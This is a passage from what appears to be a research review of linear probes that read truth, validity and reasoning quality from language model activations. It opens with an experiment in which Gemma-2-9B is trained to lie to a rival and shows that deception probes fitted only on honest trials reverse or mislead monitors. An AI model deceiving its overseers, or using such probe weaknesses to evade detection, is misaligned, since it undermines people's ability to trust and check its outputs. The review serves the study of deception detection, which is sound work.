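Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival every time. The two letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed from trial to trial, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a particular letter. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same held-out activations, so the truth was still linearly decodable. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the labels.

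This reversal has the same structure as the one for negation, with ally and rival trials in place of affirmative and negated statements. Near the output, the model has to represent the answer it is about to give. If a probe picks up both this answer and the truth, it reverses when the answer has the stronger effect on its score. In the models that reversed, probes trained on ally trials still classified rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers. Two other models always gave rivals the same answer, regardless of the bit's value. Their ally-trained probes did not reverse on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

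A probe can classify new honest examples perfectly and still reverse on deceptive ones, so checking it on more honest examples doesn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions to deceive a rival and, for each one, fitted a new probe on ally trials, where the model is honest. The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted once under another instruction and left unchanged, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, both probes were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986. A researcher who refitted the probe for every instruction could easily have mistaken a change in the probe for a change in what the model represents.

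The prompt states the bit, so a successful probe might only be finding a copy of it. Jayabahu also used prompts in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. The stated bit was decodable by layer 4, so the model probably computed the inferred bit. But Jayabahu could not train any model to lie reliably about an inferred bit, so the near-zero scores come only from the simpler game.

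*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how to test for this cause by training a probe on examples where the truth and the model's answer differ, but it doesn't establish that the same cause explains earlier failures of deception probes. The test requires labeled lies, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

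## Why do some properties separate more cleanly than others?

Probes do best on properties that a model can retrieve from memory and that a label captures exactly, such as whether a city is in a given country. Scores fall when the model has to compute the answer, even if every label is right, so label errors can't be the only cause. What the model has learned, what its training rewards, how the examples are worded and how researchers define the label probably matter too, but there is less evidence for each.

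### Retrieving a fact and computing an answer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi wrote nine sets of true and false statements that take increasing numbers of steps to evaluate. They fitted a logistic regression probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the activation at the final full stop.

| Task | Example (true, some shortened) | Layers where truth becomes readable |
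|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France. | Early to middle |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late |
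| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | Late |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late |

The probe's AUROC was about 1.0 with two cities, where the model can check each one without counting. It fell to about 0.8 with three cities, and only a little further with longer lists. This suggests that counting is the obstacle, since an effect of length alone should have kept growing.

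Transfer fell even more sharply. A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. In arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with one operation did well on new equations of the same kind, worse on equations with two operations, and worse again on those with three. A probe trained on two operations still scored below 0.65 on three.

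Truth also becomes less prominent in the activations. At layer 25, the probe direction accounted for 17% of the variation among single-fact statements and 29% among two-fact statements, but only about 1% among five-city lists and one-operation equations. The probe for one-operation equations still worked well.

Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the model could do the tasks. If Llama can't work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) in a single forward pass, its activations won't contain information about whether a given answer is correct, and a probe can't find it. The probes also had only 1,400 training examples for each counting task and 700 for each arithmetic task. By the idealized formula used earlier, a probe that scores 0.82 after 1,400 examples is compatible with a best direction that scores about 0.95. The single-fact probe was nearly perfect with only 1,116 examples, so the contrast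 between facts and counting is real, but the low scores may understate how much information the activations contain.

Asking the model to judge correctness improves some transfer. At layer 25, the probe trained on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 on the first three city tasks with bare statements, and it reached 1.00 when each statement came between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Both the question and "Answer:" seem to be necessary. Without "Answer:", the probe directions stayed close to those for bare statements. When a nonsense sentence replaced the question but "Answer:" remained, transfer looked about the same as for bare statements.

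A likely reason is that at "Answer:" the model is about to give a verdict, whatever the topic, and the probe partly detects that verdict. Even with the question, transfer to counting stayed low, and a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on that task. The limits on these harder tasks appeared in all four Llama and Gemma models tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### Facts the model doesn't know

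A probe can't detect even a simple fact if the model never learned it. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes evidence that linear relations between a subject and its attribute tend to form only when the two often occur together in the training data.

Vicidomini argues that knowledge also affects the number of dimensions that truth occupies. He thinks a single direction captures most of the signal for facts the model knows, while the signal for unknown facts is spread over many. He doesn't count dimensions, however. His measure is how far a single direction falls short of a full linear probe, here for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

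| Statements | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model knows far fewer of the CounterFact facts than the common facts, yet the gap is only 0.011 wider for CounterFact. This difference could easily be noise, since Vicidomini puts the sampling error of a single AUROC at about 0.022 with 250 pairs. The large jump comes from mixing two datasets. He attributes it to truth having somewhat different directions for different kinds of material, which is separate from how well the model knows the facts.

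He also reports that within each model family the gap shrinks as the model knows more, but his table has exceptions. The two Llama-3.2 models fit the pattern, with the gap falling from 0.141 to 0.118 as the share of facts known rises from 36% to 42%. In the Granite models the share rises from 26% to 34%, but the gap grows slightly, from 0.144 to 0.150. The chat version of Gemma-2-2B knows slightly fewer facts than the base version, yet its gap is 0.007, compared with 0.098 for the base version. Across all 14 models, the correlation between the share known and the gap is about −0.07.

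The full probe's score follows knowledge more closely. The three base Qwen2.5 models know 28%, 32% and 38% of the facts, and the probe's scores on them were 0.762, 0.854 and 0.882. Over all 14 models the correlation is about 0.42, which is weak evidence with so few models, and models that know more are often larger too. Knowledge probably strengthens the truth signal, but these data don't show that it reduces the number of directions. A cleaner test would split the facts into those one model can and can't complete, then compare the two groups.

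Vicidomini recommends checking that a model can do a task before studying its activations. In an informal trial, Qwen2.5-1.5B couldn't complete simple arguments about made-up objects, such as one with the premises that A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C. A null result from probing that model for logical truth would therefore be weak evidence about how models represent logic.

### What training rewards

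Recognizing truth can help a model predict text. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposed that it helps because truthful writers resemble one another. A model that infers from the first few sentences what kind of writer produced them can better predict the rest.

Ravfogel and colleagues reduced this idea to the toy model described earlier, in which two neighboring statements are either both correct or both random. They also calculated how much the model gains by tracking truth. If a share ρ of the sequences is true and there are very many possible attributes, the average loss on the second attribute falls by

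H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The gain is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are, but even the smaller gain was enough for a linear truth direction to form. With 99% true sequences, a one-layer transformer memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. No truth direction formed when every sequence was true. Small transformers trained on pairs of CounterFact sentences also memorized the facts first and developed a linear truth direction later.

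The evidence from real models is less direct. Llama-3-8B assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after false sentences than after true ones, and adding a truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows how the direction arose in training. The news data mentioned earlier are weaker support than they seem, because factuality labels of that kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An event can therefore be labeled "false" when the article accurately reports that it did not happen.

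The same incentive could in principle produce a direction for sound reasoning, if flawed steps tend to occur near other flawed steps. Ravfogel and colleagues' model can't test this, because its facts have no logical connections to one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, comes closer. He trained transformers from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct derivation and once with an incorrect one, and measured

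share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong versions).

A model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores 50%. The more common method, which compares the correct version with one wrong version, would give such a model a much higher score. If there are 12 possible errors, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct version and about 0.04 to each wrong one, so the correct version is more probable in every comparison.

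In Krestnikov's experiments with random errors, the correct derivation got 59.0% of the probability in a model with 86 million parameters, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the wrong versions were a little shorter. Another false rule, which altered only the first multiplication, left a preference for the correct version (55.6%), and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference. He studied outputs, not activations, but his results suggest that prediction alone does little to make a model distinguish correct reasoning from a mistake that writers make consistently.

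Training a model to predict text doesn't reliably favor truth over plausibility. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true.

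Reasoning models get further training that usually rewards a correct final answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can also judge the steps. They altered math solutions by deleting a premise, shuffling the steps, removing an essential step or substituting a circular argument, but always kept the original answer. The nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they recognized between 25% (OpenAI's o1) and 83% (Claude Fable 5) of the altered solutions as flawed. People solved 81% of an easier set of problems and recognized 75% of the flawed solutions.

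Linear probes found some representation of valid reasoning in four open-weight models, but the activations did not reliably mark these altered solutions as invalid. Replacing the activations of the final answer with those of a wrong answer often flipped the model's verdict, so the answer influences the judgment. A probe trained only on solutions whose reasoning and answer are both right or both wrong could therefore be detecting either one, which is the same kind of ambiguity as in a probe trained on Jayabahu's ally trials.

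Sun and colleagues attribute the failures partly to training that rewards final answers. That can't be the full explanation, because models trained to judge individual steps failed in similar ways. Some disagreement may also come from different standards for what counts as an error. People scored close to chance on solutions with a missing step, perhaps because many readers fill in a small gap without counting it as an error.

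### New details and logical contradictions

How clearly the wording shows a property also affects the score. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2 models a source text followed by a sentence that either agreed with it or did not. A logistic regression probe then classified the sentence using the activation at the final full stop. Its F1 was 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets of news articles, but 0.75 on short stories whose endings contradict earlier details, such as one where a bald character goes for a haircut.

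The news task is easier partly because a GPT-4.1 model wrote the unsupported sentences by adding a made-up detail, while the supported sentences could use only information from the article. A probe can therefore do well by detecting new material. In the stories, the contradiction usually comes from combining two pieces of information. A measure of how many words and phrases are new had an F1 of 0.66 on the stories. If half the endings are contradictions, a classifier that called every ending a contradiction would score about the same.

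Two other results suggest that the probe responds to novelty. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest-scoring ones consistently contained repeated phrases. They also used the probe direction to steer Gemma-2-2B. Steering one way raised the share of summaries with unsupported content to 86% and cut repetition to below 5%. Steering the other way raised repetition to 84%, but 35% of summaries still contained unsupported content.

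Novelty doesn't explain everything, since the probe beat the word-based measure on the stories, and a larger, 27-billion-parameter model reached 0.84. Training the 9-billion-parameter model on 1,000 correct story endings raised its F1 from 0.75 to 0.89. That gain is hard to interpret if some of those endings were also in the probe's test data, because the model could have recognized them.

### Ratings that merge several properties

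A city is either in France or it isn't, but a rating of reasoning often combines several judgments. Suppose raters score each reasoning trace for rigor and brevity, and researchers add the scores. Suppose also that one entry of the activation vector is +1 if the trace contains many written-out checks and −1 if it contains few.

| Trace | Activation | Rigor | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
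| A | +1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | +1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D | −1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A probe separates the rigorous traces (A and B) from the others perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and with the opposite sign it separates the brief ones (C and D) just as well. But the activations of the traces with a high total (B and D) average 0, as do those of the other two (A and C), and the AUROC for the total is 0.5. A non-linear probe wouldn't help, because A and B have the same activation but different labels for the total. The two difference-of-means directions, +2 for rigor and −2 for brevity, cancel when the ratings are added.

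Researchers can avoid this by fitting a separate probe to each rating, as Haldar and colleagues did for summaries. It is not yet known whether directions cancel in ratings of reasoning. Merging ratings can also inflate a probe's score. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that logical validity and plausibility have similar directions, so a probe trained on a blend of the two could score well without separating valid arguments from plausible ones.

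### Limiting factors by property

No single explanation covers every property researchers have probed. Some high scores in the table below need as much caution as the low ones.

| Property | Best evidence | Likely limiting factor |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of common facts | AUROC 0.99 (Vicidomini) | Unfamiliar wording |
| Truth of obscure facts | AUROC 0.85 (Vicidomini) | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
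| Truth of a count over five cities | AUROC 0.82 (Poulis and colleagues) | Computation, and perhaps too little training data |
| Unsupported details in news summaries | F1 0.97–0.99 (O'Neill and colleagues) | New wording inflates the score |
| Logical contradictions in stories | F1 0.75 (O'Neill and colleagues) | Need to combine several statements |
| Correctness of the model's answer | AUROC 0.93 within problems on Countdown (Yeung and Ramaswamy) | Problem difficulty inflates scores pooled across problems |
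| Kind of reasoning | 100% accuracy (Sahoo and colleagues) | Each kind comes from a different dataset |
| Logical validity | Steering flips nearly all verdicts (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | Overlap with plausibility |
| Step at which a solution fails | Little or no better than a rule based on length (Subhnil and colleagues) | Noisy labels that depend on later steps |
| Rated quality of a solution | F1 80–90% for high against low ratings (Li and colleagues) | Merged criteria and the rater's habits |

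### Does truth only look easier?

A skeptic could argue that truth has no special status in the activations, and that the scores differ because researchers have tested truth on short, uniform statements with certain labels and reasoning on long, varied texts with doubtful labels. The drop in scores from common to obscure facts supports this view, because the property stays the same and only the material gets harder. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* also supports it. The paper's detector was trained only on reasoning benchmarks but also beat the competing detectors on factual completion and fact checking, which suggests a common signal for correct answers.

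Label errors alone can't explain the whole gap. By the formula given earlier, mislabeling 20% of the test examples would lower an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.78. Lowering it to 0.52 would take an error rate of about 48%, which is nearly random labeling. Poulis and colleagues' counting and arithmetic labels are exact, yet scores still fell as the tasks got harder. The tasks are harder because of the computation they require, so a skeptic who attributes the drop to difficulty concedes much of the argument.

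Comparing several properties in one model isn't enough to explain why some separate more cleanly than others. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared toxicity, sentiment, truth and reasoning in Gemma-2-2B and found that each becomes readable at different layers. But their reasoning label contrasts multi-step questions from one dataset with trivia questions from another, so the probe could be detecting format or topic, as it could in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment.

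A fair comparison would fit both probes to the same activations. Short arguments about geography make this possible:

| Argument | Conclusion | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid is north of Oslo, and Oslo is north of Seville, so Madrid is north of Seville. | True | Valid |
| Seville is north of Cairo, and Cairo is north of Madrid, so Seville is north of Madrid. | False | Valid |
| Madrid is north of Lisbon, and Seville is north of Lisbon, so Madrid is north of Seville. | True | Invalid |
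| Madrid is north of Lisbon, and Seville is north of Lisbon, so Seville is north of Madrid. | False | Invalid |

Each argument has exactly one false premise, so counting false premises reveals neither label. A program could generate 10,000 such arguments with exact labels, using "south of" in some of them so that the order of the names doesn't reveal whether the argument is valid. Researchers would take the activation at the final full stop and fit one probe for the truth of the conclusion and another for validity, using the same training examples for both. They would also ask the model whether each conclusion is true and whether each argument is valid, then compare the probes on arguments where it answers both questions correctly.

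If the truth probe then scores 0.97 and the validity probe 0.60, the skeptic's explanation would fail, at least for that model and token, because both probes have the same texts, sample size and label quality. If both score about 0.97, the skeptic is probably right about short arguments. The researchers could then look for what lowers the scores elsewhere by changing one thing at a time. They could add steps to the arguments, swap a known share of the labels at random, or replace the exact validity labels with another model's ratings.
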